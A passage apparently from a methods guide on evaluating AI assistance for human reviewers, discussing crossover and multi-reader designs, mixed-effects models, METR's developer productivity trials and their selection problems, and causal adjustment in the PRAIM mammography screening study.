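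Many medical studies use a fixed order. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, had three radiologists assess mammograms from 758 women, half of whom had cancer. The radiologists read them all without AI first, then again with AI six weeks later. The share of cancers they caught fell from 81% to 75%, while the share of healthy women they correctly cleared rose from 67% to 86%. Counting both kinds of correct decision equally, accuracy rose from 74.1% to 80.5%. The average time per mammogram fell from 21 seconds to 13.

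The AI probably caused much of the shift in decisions. On its own, it caught fewer cancers than the radiologists and cleared more healthy women, and when they used it, they too caught fewer cancers and cleared more healthy women than before. But Al-Bazzaz and colleagues suggest that the radiologists, who did not know how common cancer was in the set, gradually noticed and changed their standards. By the second session, they had already been through all 758 cases. Nobody read the mammograms twice without AI, so we can't tell how many decisions would have changed anyway. It is even less clear that the AI saved time, because practice sped up Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists. An earlier study had found that AI made reading slower, and Al-Bazzaz and colleagues speculate that the discrepancy comes from how the software displayed its results. They do not list the order of the sessions as a limitation.

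Researchers sometimes choose a fixed order on purpose. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, the unassisted reading always came first so that the AI's output could not influence it, but any improvement from practice then makes the assistant look better. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* put the assisted session first, so practice would make the assistant look worse. A study described as randomized can also have a fixed order in part. Playford, Brescacin and colleagues (2026), in *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, had five cardiologists read 100 heart scans unassisted before telling them about the AI, and then 100 more with it. After four weeks the cardiologists read all 200 again, half of them with AI. Assisted readings took 24% less time, but in the first round they always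 came after the cardiologists had practised on 100 scans.

In *AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images*, Twilt, Saha and colleagues (2025) had 61 readers each judge half of their assigned scans with AI and half without, in alternating blocks. Four weeks later, the readers judged the same scans in a new order with the conditions switched. Practice within a session and any improvement between sessions therefore affected both conditions about equally. Readers caught 96.8% of significant cancers with AI and 94.3% without, and correctly cleared 50.1% of the other patients with AI and 46.7% without.

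Agarwal and colleagues ran several designs in parallel. Some radiologists saw each case once, some saw cases repeatedly, at least two weeks apart, and some always gave their unassisted judgement first. If such designs give similar results, those results are unlikely to depend on memory of the cases or the order of conditions.

A crossover design works best when trusted labels are scarce and reviewers easily forget items, as they may forget one scan among hundreds. It works poorly for software review because a reviewer who has found a bug will probably remember it.

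### Many readers and many cases

The multi-reader, multi-case design is standard in radiology for studies whose results should generalize to other readers and patients. A group of readers judges the same cases in every condition, and the analysis treats both readers and cases as samples from larger populations. The design is usually a crossover, so it handles difficulty the same way other crossovers do and carries the same risks of memory and practice effects.

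A fully crossed design, in which every reader judges every scan in both conditions, would have required 43,920 judgements from Twilt and colleagues' 61 readers of 360 scans. The researchers instead divided readers and scans at random into six smaller studies, each with 60 scans and 8 to 11 readers, which reduced the total to 7,320. They stratified the division by hospital, cancer frequency and reader experience so that no group got an unusual share of cancers or novices.

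This design makes good use of expensive labels because several people judge each labelled item. However, it often has too few readers. Results from three or five readers are weak evidence of how another radiologist would respond to the assistant, however many scans each one reads. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues used a chi-squared test, which ignores differences between readers, so their *p*-values apply only to the three radiologists they studied.

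### Allowing for differences between items

A mixed-effects model applies the same idea to any of these designs. For reviewer *i* and item *j*, with *A* equal to 1 if the reviewer had the assistant and 0 otherwise,

log-odds of a correct judgement = *β*₀ + *β*₁*A* + *u*ᵢ + *v*ⱼ + *A*(*a*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ).

Here *u*ᵢ is the reviewer's skill and *v*ⱼ is the item's easiness, each relative to the average. Without the assistant, the model has the same form as the item response formula used to measure difficulty. The average effect of assistance is *β*₁, while *a*ᵢ and *b*ⱼ are the extra benefit for this reviewer and on this item. The model treats *u*ᵢ, *v*ⱼ, *a*ᵢ and *b*ⱼ as random draws from distributions whose spread it estimates from the data.

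Researchers often include *u*ᵢ and *v*ⱼ but leave out *a*ᵢ and *b*ⱼ. Sossavi and colleagues, for instance, checked their results with a model that had random terms only for the patient and the second reader. Such a model allows some items to be harder than others but assumes that a given change of condition shifts the log-odds by the same amount on every item. That assumption is false for an AI assistant that is right on some items and wrong on others.

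Leaving out *b*ⱼ amounts to treating the items in the study as the only ones that matter. A simpler version of the model, with accuracy in percentage points and every reviewer judging every item in both conditions, shows the consequence. With *R* reviewers and *N* items,

(standard error)² = *s*ₐ² / *R* + *s*_b² / *N* + 2*s*ₑ² / (*R* × *N*),

where *s*ₐ is how much the effect varies between reviewers, *s*_b how much it varies between items, and *s*ₑ the noise in a single judgement. Suppose these are 5, 20 and 40 points.

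| Reviewers | Items | Standard error, items as a sample | Standard error, items as the whole population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 4.9 points | 1.9 points |
| 100 | 20 | 4.7 points | 1.4 points |
| 50 | 40 | 3.5 points | 1.4 points |

With 50 reviewers and 20 items, an observed gain of 5 points has a 95% interval of about 1 to 9 if we ignore the variation between items, and about −5 to 15 if we include it. For the same reason, the advantage on Riedl and Weidmann's 20 law-school questions was no longer clear once this variation was included. Doubling the number of reviewers barely narrows the wider interval, because the uncertainty comes from having only 20 items. The narrower interval is correct if the study is only about those 20 items, as when a company must check a fixed list of documents, but not if the study makes a claim about documents of that kind in general.

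Three reviewers or ten items are too few for the model to estimate how much the effect of assistance varies, and statistical software may then report zero variation. Dropping the variation term from the model would again make the results look more precise than they are, so it is better to collect more items.

### What to settle in advance

The practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues wanted shared libraries of tasks, partly to share the work of finding realistic and suitably difficult ones. One suggested asking experts and decision-makers before a study how well its tasks represent real work, and preregistering what different results would imply. Practitioners recommended measuring participants' experience with AI before assigning them to conditions, and stratifying on it. They also proposed monitoring unassisted participants for AI use, blocking websites and offering an "amnesty"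 in which people can admit to breaking the rules. Some would then exclude those who broke the rules, but that can make the randomized groups less comparable.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* turns such advice into 33 guidelines. Researchers should collect baseline data before randomizing, and studies with fewer than 500 participants should assign them in balanced blocks within strata. The report should state which software and random seed produced the assignment, who carried it out, and how researchers concealed upcoming assignments. The strata it names are based on participants' expertise and familiarity with AI. An oversight study should also stratify items by difficulty and set the rules for excluding items before randomizing.

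Under the guidelines, researchers should also register a public plan before collecting data, with one primary outcome and a list of the subgroups to compare. Playford and colleagues' results show why such a plan matters. Across all five cardiologists, AI raised the main accuracy score by 0.018 (*p* = 0.064). Without the one cardiologist whose accuracy got worse with AI, the gain was 0.028 (*p* = 0.005). Playford and colleagues label the second analysis exploratory and say they made it after the fact. If they had presented it as the main result, few readers could have known that the exclusion depended on the outcome.

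Two of the recommendations require larger samples. For new claims about the effects of AI, the guidelines set the significance threshold at 0.005 instead of 0.05, which would raise the 63 reviewers per group in the earlier example to about 107. According to the guidelines, testing whether an effect differs between subgroups also takes about four times the sample needed for the main effect. That figure assumes the difference is as large as the main effect. If it is half as large, the study needs 16 times the sample. To answer a question such as whether assistance helps more on hard items, a study needs more items, and extra reviewers are no substitute. Nobody has yet tested whether studies that follow the guidelines are more reliable.

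### Whether small studies should test hypotheses at all

Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience to insert DNA into bacteria and get the bacteria to produce a precursor of insulin. The researchers randomly assigned five of them to use ChatGPT and the internet, and the other five to use only the internet. Three of the five with ChatGPT completed the procedure on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it.

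From this pilot they concluded that formal hypothesis testing "does not make sense for uplift studies". They argue that people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, that success is too hard to measure, and that regulators do not currently need a single yes-or-no answer. They would rather record in detail what people do at each step, including the kinds of mistakes they make. Their own observations support this approach. In early trials, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. Comparing success rates would not have revealed this error, which suggests how such a tool fails and where a developer might limit misuse.

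Others agree with much of this. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends using screen recordings and interviews to explain how an effect arises, and stating in every abstract whether the study is exploratory. One of Paskov and colleagues' practitioners also preferred estimating the size of an effect to testing only its direction. With five people per group, a significance test is nearly useless anyway. Even if everyone with ChatGPT had succeeded and everyone without it had failed, the *p*-value would have been 0.008, above the 0.005 threshold.

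The argument from human variety is weaker, because variety is the main reason to randomize and to recruit enough people. Romero-Severson and colleagues want to describe how AI changes what people do, which is a causal claim and so needs a comparison group. A recording of a reviewer accepting a false claim after reading the assistant's argument for it can't show whether the reviewer would have accepted it without the assistant. Small samples limit descriptions as much as tests, since a habit seen in three of five people may be peculiar to those three.

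Readers can still draw a conclusion when a paper avoids a significance test. Romero-Severson and colleagues call their results consistent with uplift. A 95% interval for the difference in first-attempt success runs from roughly −16 to +73 percentage points, so the results are also consistent with no effect and with moderate harm. Reporting that interval would have informed readers better than either a significance test or the word "consistent".

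Their position is most persuasive for the kind of work they studied, where one attempt takes three days and needs an observer in the room. Most oversight tasks take far less time and effort. A reviewer can check dozens of claims in an afternoon, so a team can watch a few people closely to learn how the assistant misleads them, then run a randomized study with enough items to measure how often it does.

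## Handling withheld tasks, unfinished tasks and ignored assignments

Random assignment balances task difficulty across conditions only if participants submit their tasks regardless of which condition they might be assigned, finish them, and follow the assignment. In METR's two trials with software developers, many did not do all three. The trials measured time instead of accuracy, but people reviewing AI outputs can also withhold items, abandon them or ignore their assignments.

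### Two trials with software developers

For the first trial, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work on large open-source projects they already knew well. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models, but they could choose not to use AI.

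The developers completed 246 tasks, which took 19% longer when AI was available. They had forecast that AI would cut the time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%.

The forecasts also helped to correct a chance difference in difficulty. In the raw averages, AI-allowed tasks took 34% longer. But developers had expected those tasks to be slower anyway, forecasting 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 for the AI-disallowed tasks. Becker and colleagues therefore fitted

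log(time) = *α* + *β* × *A* + *δ* × log(forecast time without AI) + error,

where *A* is 1 for AI-allowed tasks and 0 for the others. This compares tasks with similar forecasts, and the change in time due to AI is e^*β* − 1, or 19%.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. METR (2026) reports these estimates:

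| | Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, consider the new data unreliable. Taken at face value, the data show that AI went from slowing developers down to perhaps speeding them up a little. The main reason for doubt is that a growing number of developers refused to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks they did not want to do without it. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand.

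METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made both problems worse. Once tasks were assigned, some developers were less likely to finish the ones they had to do without AI, and one developer finished none of those. Others found it hard to report their time because they worked on something else while an AI agent ran.

A hint of this appeared in the first trial. Becker and colleagues noted that heavy users of AI might not take part, and one participant said afterwards that they would be unlikely to join another such study because they did not want to do half their work without AI.

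### Withheld tasks

Because developers withhold tasks before the coin toss, the comparison stays fair but covers a different set of tasks. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI would cut the time by 10% on 60 of them and by 50% on the other 40, an average saving of 26%. If the developer withholds 30 of the 40 that AI helps most, a perfectly run trial of the remaining 70 tasks will find an average saving of

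(60 × 10% + 10 × 50%) / 70 = 15.7%.

This result is correct for the 70 tasks but about 10 points too low for the developer's work as a whole. Similarly, when enthusiastic AI users refuse to take part, the result is correct only for the people who remain.

METR argues from this that its estimates are probably a lower bound on how much AI speeds developers up. The argument depends on developers being able to tell which tasks AI will help with most, though they need not know how much it will help. The first trial provides evidence that they can. Developers were wrong about the average effect, but the more time they expected AI to save on a task, the less it slowed them down. On tasks where they expected it to save at least a third of the time, it did not slow them down.

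An outside reanalysis of the follow-up's public data is consistent with this. The estimated speedup is 6% overall, 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The developer who gained most had an estimated speedup of 25%. The analyst chose the one-hour cut-off after some experimentation, favouring one that gave a large contrast, and did not calculate margins of error, so the difference between 12% and 5% may be noise.

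The reanalysis also gives a rough guess of 20% for the speedup without selection, assuming that half the sample is missing and that the missing developers resemble the one with the largest gain. Missing tasks alone would matter much less. If developers had withheld half of all tasks and AI would have sped those up by 12%, the overall speedup would rise only from 6% to about 9%. But a task that takes 2 hours with AI and 20 without is far outside the range of these averages, and reanalyzing the submitted tasks can't show how common such tasks are.

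METR's estimates are not strict lower bounds. Chance alone could have made them too high, and some of the trial's other problems could bias them in either direction. For example, some developers had switched to kinds of work that suit AI agents, so a large time saving might come from work of little value. METR judges these problems less severe than the selection effects.

We also can't read the change from +19% to −18% as a year's progress in AI. Only 10 of the 16 original developers came back, their pay had fallen by two-thirds, and the tasks they were willing to submit had probably changed too.

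Even a trial without selection would not show how far its result applies elsewhere. *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats the early-2025 result as one draw from the many trials METR might have run with other developers and projects. A single trial can't show how much such results vary, so the post uses the variation seen in collections of medical and economic trials. It estimates that a repeat could have found anything from 55% less time to 193% more, and that the probability that the average effect is a slowdown is between 66% and 79%. The range of possible results is wide mostly because of the variation taken from those other trials, and nobody knows whether trials of AI tools vary as much as trials of drugs. But applying METR's narrower interval of +2% to +39% to other settings would mean assuming that results do not vary between trials at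 all, which is even less plausible.

### Unfinished tasks

Losing tasks after random assignment can bias the comparison. If people give up on hard tasks mainly when they have no AI, AI will look less useful than it is.

In the first trial, three developers left 7 AI-disallowed tasks unfinished, and four left 6 AI-allowed tasks unfinished. Among developers who left no tasks unfinished, the slowdown was 21%, close to the main result. Developers also dropped 24 tasks on purpose, 11 of them because the task proved too hard. They said their access to AI did not influence these decisions, and Becker and colleagues reached the same conclusion after reviewing the tasks.

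The number of completed tasks leaves a little doubt about whether dropped tasks affected the result. Developers completed 136 AI-allowed tasks and 110 AI-disallowed ones, and a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten. But if all 24 dropped tasks had been AI-disallowed, the original split would have been 142 to 141, and the abandoned hard tasks would explain some of the slowdown. The forecasts would correct for only part of this, since a developer who gives up on a task has often underestimated it. Researchers can prevent this doubt by reporting how many tasks were assigned to each condition and how many were completed.

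When some outcomes are missing, researchers can calculate the best and worst cases. Suppose a study assigns 100 items to each condition. Assisted reviewers finish all 100 and get 80 right. Unassisted reviewers finish only 85 and get 68 right. Accuracy on the finished items is 80% in both conditions, so the assistant appears to have no effect.

If the unassisted reviewers would have got all 15 missing items wrong, their accuracy on the full set would be 68%. If they would have got all 15 right, it would be 83%. The true difference on these items is therefore between

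80 − 83 = −3 points and 80 − 68 = +12 points.

These bounds require no assumption about why the items went missing, but they leave out sampling error. With 100 independent judgements in each condition, sampling error would extend each end by another 11 or 12 points.

Measuring difficulty beforehand can give a more useful estimate. If unassisted reviewers usually get 50% of hard items and 90% of easy items right, and the missing items are 12 hard ones and 3 easy ones, we would expect 8.7 more correct answers. Unassisted accuracy would then be 76.7%, and the gain would be 3.3 points. This assumes that the missing items are typical of their difficulty group. They may well be harder, because reviewers chose to abandon them, so a report should also give the bounds.

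Losing the same number of items in both conditions does not guarantee a fair comparison, because one group might have abandoned the hardest items and the other a random selection. If assisted reviewers had also finished only 85 items and got 68 right, the observed difference would still be zero, but the bounds would widen to −15 and +15.

Worst-case bounds don't work for average time, because an unfinished task could have taken any amount of time. Researchers can instead set a time limit and compare the shares of tasks finished within it. If people finish more than half the tasks in each condition, researchers can also compare median times, counting each unfinished task as longer than the limit.

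In an oversight study, researchers may do better to decide in advance what a missing judgement means. If an unreviewed answer would go straight to a customer, they can count an item that the reviewer abandons as a failure of oversight. In the example, the rate of correct judgements delivered is then 80% against 68%, a gain of 12 percentage points. That outcome has no missing data, though it combines the reviewers' accuracy with their willingness to finish.

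### Ignored assignments

Participants may also finish a task but ignore their assigned condition. Becker and colleagues checked a sample of screen recordings from the first trial. Developers did not prompt an AI model in about 16% of the 44 recordings of tasks where AI was allowed, and they used AI in 3 of the 54 recordings of tasks where it was not allowed.

The usual response is to compare the conditions as assigned, whether or not people complied. This gives the intention-to-treat effect, such as METR's 19%. The comparison preserves the balance created by randomization and measures how performance changes when a team makes an assistant available. But it understates the effect of using the assistant.

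In the following hypothetical study, keeping only the cases in which people followed instructions would hide a large gain, because whether reviewers use the assistant depends on how hard the item is.

| Kind of item | Share of items | Accuracy with the assistant | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: reviewers never use the assistant | 30% | – | 90% |
| Medium: reviewers use it only if assigned to | 60% | 80% | 70% |
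| Hard: reviewers always find a way to use it | 10% | 50% | – |

Reviewers use the assistant on 70% of items in the assisted condition and on 10% in the unassisted condition. Overall accuracy is 80% in the assisted condition and 74% in the unassisted condition, so the intention-to-treat effect is 6 points. If the researchers discard every item on which a reviewer ignored the assignment, the assisted condition loses its easy items and the unassisted condition loses its hard ones. Accuracy is then 75.7% with the assistant and 76.7% without it, so the assistant appears to lower accuracy by 1 point even though it adds 10 points on most items.

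Researchers can recover the 10 points without knowing which items are which. Reviewers behave the same way on the easy and hard items in both conditions, so the whole difference comes from the medium ones. These are the compliers, the cases where the assignment decides whether the reviewer uses the assistant. The effect among compliers is

intention-to-treat effect / difference in use = 6 / (0.70 − 0.10) = 10 points.

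Besides random assignment, the calculation assumes that the assignment affects accuracy only by changing whether people use the assistant. It also assumes that nobody would do the reverse of what they are told, using the assistant only when they are not supposed to. The assignment must change how often people use the assistant, and the study must record that use correctly. The margin of error grows along with the estimate, so a margin of ±4 points on the 6-point estimate becomes about ±7 on the 10-point estimate.

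The same method gives a slowdown of about 25% among compliers in METR's first trial. The recordings suggest that AI use was 78 percentage points higher on AI-allowed tasks. Dividing the effect on the log scale of METR's model by this difference gives 0.174 / 0.78 = 0.223, or a 25% slowdown. But developers had AI autocomplete switched on for most AI-allowed tasks, including some on which they never prompted a model. Having AI available could therefore change their work even when the recordings count them as non-users, which violates the first assumption. If autocomplete counts as use, nearly all of them complied and the estimated slowdown is close to 19%.

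Oversight studies can have the same problem. A reviewer might glance at a verdict on the screen without opening the assistant, or read less carefully because help is available. In either case, the log would show no use even though the assistant had affected the judgement.

### Encouraging use instead of forbidding it

If people refuse to work without AI, researchers can leave it available to everyone and randomize something that makes people more likely to use it. In this encouragement design, the assistant might open automatically on a random half of the items and need a click on the rest. Suppose reviewers use it on 65% of the items where it opens automatically and 40% of the items where it needs a click, and their accuracy is 2 points higher on the automatic items. The effect among compliers is then 2 / (0.65 − 0.40) = 8 points, under the same assumptions as before.

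The weaker the encouragement, the more items the study needs. In this example, the margin of error on the 8-point estimate is four times as wide as on the 2-point estimate. The encouragement must also affect results only by changing whether reviewers use the assistant. A reminder to "check this carefully with the assistant" would not meet this requirement, because it might make reviewers more careful even if they never open the assistant.

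An encouragement design would only partly solve METR's problem. Developers could submit every task, since nobody would forbid them to use AI. But they would use AI with or without encouragement on the tasks they now withhold, so those tasks would contribute nothing to the estimate. The design measures the effect on tasks where people are undecided about using the assistant, which may differ greatly from the effect on tasks where they feel they can't do without it.

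### Reducing refusals

In METR's trials, the developers chose the tasks, which made the work realistic but let them withhold some tasks. One remedy METR lists is to give everyone a fixed task. Oversight studies can adopt this easily, and most already do, because researchers usually choose the items. Drawing the items at random from the AI outputs that reviewers normally check would also keep the work realistic. Reviewers can still abandon an item or decline to take part, but the researchers will know which items went unjudged.

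METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) piloted this approach. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program for fine-tuning an AI model, and METR randomly assigned them to one of two Anthropic models, the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Nobody had to work without AI, which removes the main reason for refusing, but the result covers a single task and shows only how much better one model is than the other. An oversight study that compared two assistants in this way would not show whether either is better than none, or whether both mislead reviewers about the same false claims.

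Higher pay should persuade more people to accept an unassisted condition. METR attributes most of the selection to developers' higher expectations of AI, but pay and tools changed together, so we can't tell how much selection a return to $150 an hour would prevent. Paskov and colleagues note that performance incentives make a study more realistic but also give the unassisted group a reason to cheat. Researchers studying AI review could pay a fixed amount for finishing every assigned item, which discourages people from abandoning hard ones, and limit any accuracy bonus to sessions they can monitor.

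Short, intensive sessions make it easier to monitor reviewers and to manage refusals to work without AI. A reviewer who would never give up AI for a month may agree to do so for an afternoon. That is enough time to check short items such as factual claims, but not to review a large code change or several days of an agent's work, and reviewers may have no time to learn when to trust the assistant. Paskov and colleagues describe this as a general trade-off, in which short, controlled studies protect the comparison but may not reflect how people use AI in practice.

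Researchers could also assign each person to work with or without AI throughout. Participants would then have no reason to hold back particular tasks, since all their work would be in the same condition. METR warns that this would make refusals to take part a bigger problem and reduce statistical power. Researchers using this design in an oversight study should get reviewers' agreement to either condition before assigning them, and calculate bounds on the effect of assistance if more unassisted than assisted reviewers drop out.

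Uneven odds of being assigned to work with or without AI might also help, though METR does not list them. A developer who won't accept an even chance of working without AI may accept a one-in-five chance. A study with an 80:20 split needs about 56% more tasks than one with an even split to reach the same precision, but an oversight study with many short items could often include that many. If people listed all their tasks, with forecasts, before deciding which to submit, researchers could also see how the withheld tasks differ.

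METR has also looked for evidence that does not require anyone to give up AI. In one of its *Notes*, METR tried to set an upper limit on productivity gains using 5,305 transcripts of its staff's work with the coding agent Claude Code. In a survey published in May (METR, 2026), 349 technical workers reported a median threefold increase in speed, while their median estimates of the increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR cautions that such answers may be too high, because developers in its first trial overestimated AI's effect by about 40 percentage points.

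METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on the company's internal information, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Trials are still the better test of cause and effect, though METR expects they may become more expensive as the extra effort of working without AI grows.

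## Estimating the effect when reviewers chose when to use AI

Sometimes researchers have only records of ordinary work, in which reviewers chose when to use the assistant. Such records can cover far more items than an experiment could. But reviewers' choices can bias the comparison between assisted and unassisted reviews, so researchers have to find out what influenced those choices and adjust for it.

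The largest study of this kind in mammography is PRAIM, which Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) describe in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. PRAIM covers 461,818 women screened at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently. If either found them suspicious, a conference of radiologists decided whether to recall her for more tests. For each examination, the 119 radiologists could choose between their usual viewing software and a viewer with AI support from the company Vara.

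### How the easy cases ended up with the AI

The AI viewer tagged an examination "normal" if the AI rated it highly unsuspicious, which was true of more than half. It also provided a "safety net" for the 1.5% that the AI rated most suspicious. If the radiologist judged one of these unsuspicious, the viewer marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

Radiologists could see the "normal" tags in the worklist before choosing a viewer. Feedback sessions during data collection revealed that some radiologists used the AI viewer to read all the examinations tagged normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest. They did this because the AI viewer at first lacked a synchronized zoom, which helps with suspicious images, and because the conference ran more smoothly if both readers had annotated in the same software.

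As a result, 59.4% of the examinations in the AI group were tagged normal, compared with 53.3% in the control group. Nearly all the cancers were in untagged examinations, so the control group had more cancers to find. Eisemann and colleagues call the selection bias severe and dropped their original analysis plan because of it. They simulated data with this reading behaviour, tested several statistical methods on it, and adopted the only one that gave unbiased results with enough statistical power.

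The reading times are easy to misread in a similar way. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations tagged normal and 67 seconds on the others. The study timed only readings in the AI viewer, so this difference compares easier and harder examinations, all read with AI, and does not measure the time AI saved.

### Reworking the published figures

Vara's software computed a tag for every woman, including those whose radiologists never saw it. The published counts therefore let us compare examinations read with and without AI among those with the same tag.

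| | Cancers found with AI | Per 1,000 | Cancers found without AI | Per 1,000 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All examinations | 1,679 of 260,739 | 6.4 | 1,202 of 201,079 | 6.0 | +8% |
| Tagged normal | 20 of 154,891 | 0.13 | 25 of 107,164 | 0.23 | −45% |
| Not tagged normal | 1,659 of 105,848 | 15.7 | 1,177 of 93,915 | 12.5 | +25% |
| Standardized to the overall mix of tags | – | 6.9 | – | 5.6 | +23% |
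| Published model | – | 6.7 | – | 5.7 | +17.6% |

The crude gain is only 8%, although radiologists with AI found 25% more cancers in the untagged examinations, where almost all the cancers were. Standardizing removes the effect of the unequal mix by giving both groups the tags of the whole study, 56.7% normal and 43.3% not:

with AI: 0.567 × 0.13 + 0.433 × 15.67 = 6.9 per 1,000

without AI: 0.567 × 0.23 + 0.433 × 12.53 = 5.6 per 1,000.

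Selection hid most of the estimated benefit. The AI group found 0.46 more cancers per 1,000 women. By the selection-bias identity, this difference equals a gain of 1.21 on the examinations read with AI minus a bias of 0.75, provided the tag captures all the relevant differences between the groups.

AI assistance may have led radiologists to miss some cancers in the examinations tagged normal. At the control group's rate, the AI group would have found about 36 cancers among these examinations instead of 20. Perhaps radiologists trusted the tag and read too quickly, or perhaps they used their usual software for the less clear-cut of these cases. The difference could also be due to chance, since there were only 45 cancers in total. Any loss would be small compared with the gain elsewhere.

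The published model gives a smaller gain than the standardized figures because it also adjusts for the "reader set", the particular radiologists who read an examination. Some radiologists find more cancers than others or work at sites where more women have cancer, and these radiologists may also use AI more. The study had 547 reader sets, but the published tables don't break down cancers by reader set, so the tables alone aren't enough to reproduce this adjustment.

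### What the causal graph assumes

Eisemann and colleagues chose the two adjustment variables with a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. The part that matters most here has two chains:

cancer present → AI tag → choice of viewer

cancer present → cancer detected.

Women with cancer were less likely to get a normal tag, and some radiologists preferred their usual software for untagged cases. Cancer therefore influenced both the choice of viewer and the outcome, which makes it a confounder. Researchers can't adjust for it directly, because they don't know about the cancers that both readers missed. But if cancer affects the choice of viewer only through the tag, comparing examinations with the same tag is enough to remove this confounding. The analysis also needs to adjust for the reader set, because radiologists differ both in how often they use AI and in how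 many cancers they find.

This approach depends heavily on the assumption that what an examination showed affected the choice of viewer only through the tag. A radiologist might open an untagged examination in the AI viewer, notice a suspicious area and switch to the usual software to zoom in. The study would count this examination as unassisted because it assigned examinations to groups by the software used to submit the report. What the radiologist saw would then have influenced the choice of viewer in a way the tag does not account for.

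Eisemann and colleagues also tested 12 statistical independences that their graph implies, and all of them held. This gives the graph some support, but a test can miss a modest dependence, and no test can include a radiologist's first impression if nobody recorded it.

### Propensity scores and overlap weighting

With two tags and hundreds of reader sets, many combinations contain few examinations. Eisemann and colleagues therefore used logistic regression to combine both variables into a propensity score, the estimated probability *e* that an examination is read with AI, given its tag and reader set.

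One common way to use the score is to weight each AI-supported examination by 1/*e* and each of the others by 1/(1 − *e*). An AI-supported examination that had only a 2% chance of AI support would then count 50 times, so a few unusual cases could dominate the result. This is a real risk in PRAIM, where some reader sets almost always used the AI viewer and others almost never did.

*Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting* (Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky, 2016) proposes overlap weighting, which instead weights each item by its probability of being in the opposite group. Items reviewed with AI get a weight of 1 − *e* and items reviewed without it get *e*, so no weight exceeds 1. When the propensity scores *e* come from logistic regression, the weighted average of every variable in the model is exactly equal in the two groups. Variables left out of the model may still differ between the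 groups.

The weights also change whose effect the study estimates. Suppose three reviewers each judge 1,000 items:

| | Share of items judged with AI | Effect of AI on accuracy | Total weight in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | 95% | +2 points | 47.5 |
| Reviewer 2 | 50% | +6 points | 250 |
| Reviewer 3 | 5% | +1 point | 47.5 |

The average effect over all 3,000 items is 3 points. Overlap weighting gives 4.8 points, because the second reviewer receives 72% of the weight. The higher estimate is correct for items on which reviewers could easily have chosen either to use AI or to work without it, but it would mislead a manager who is deciding whether to give AI to everyone.

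At least as far as the tags are concerned, this probably explains little of the difference between the tag-only estimate and the model's estimate in PRAIM. Overlap weighting on the tag alone also gives a gain of 23%, because radiologists used AI at similar rates on examinations tagged normal (about 59%) and on the others (about 53%). The drop to 17.6% must come from adding the reader sets, which either removed confounding or moved the weight towards radiologists who used both viewers.

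Several other analyses gave similar results. Adjusting for individual readers instead of reader sets produced a gain of 19.0%. Adding age, screening round, breast density and the presence of a supervising radiologist gave 17.6%, which is reassuring because more women had dense breasts in the AI group (36.4%) than in the control group (31.4%). Estimates from stratification and trimmed inverse weighting also agreed with the main result. But all these methods adjust only for recorded variables, so their agreement is little evidence against confounding by a variable that none of them included.

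### Why a placebo test can miss hidden difficulty

Eisemann and colleagues also ran a placebo test with DoWhy, a software library for causal analysis. The test replaces the real treatment with an independent random variable and repeats the analysis, so the estimated effect should fall to zero (Sharma and Kiciman, *DoWhy*, 2020). In PRAIM it fell to 0.8% (95% interval −9.9% to +11.6%), and Eisemann and colleagues take this as "indicating no residual confounding".

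Passing this placebo test does not rule out selection bias. The useless assistant in the first worked example seemed to add 23.4 points because reviewers used it mostly on easy items. If a researcher shuffles the "assisted" and "unassisted" labels at random, each group will have about 60% easy items and score about 74%. The placebo effect will be about zero, even though the whole 23.4-point estimate is selection bias. The test misses this bias because shuffling removes the link between assistance and difficulty along with any link between assistance and the outcome.

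The description of PRAIM's test suggests that its placebo may have preserved the radiologists' reading behaviour. If so, the test was more demanding, and it shows that the weights remove the bias from the tag and the reader set. It still can't detect bias from something the radiologists saw but the researchers did not record, unless the placebo happened to depend on that too. Even for the bias it can detect, the interval allows an error of about 10% in either direction.

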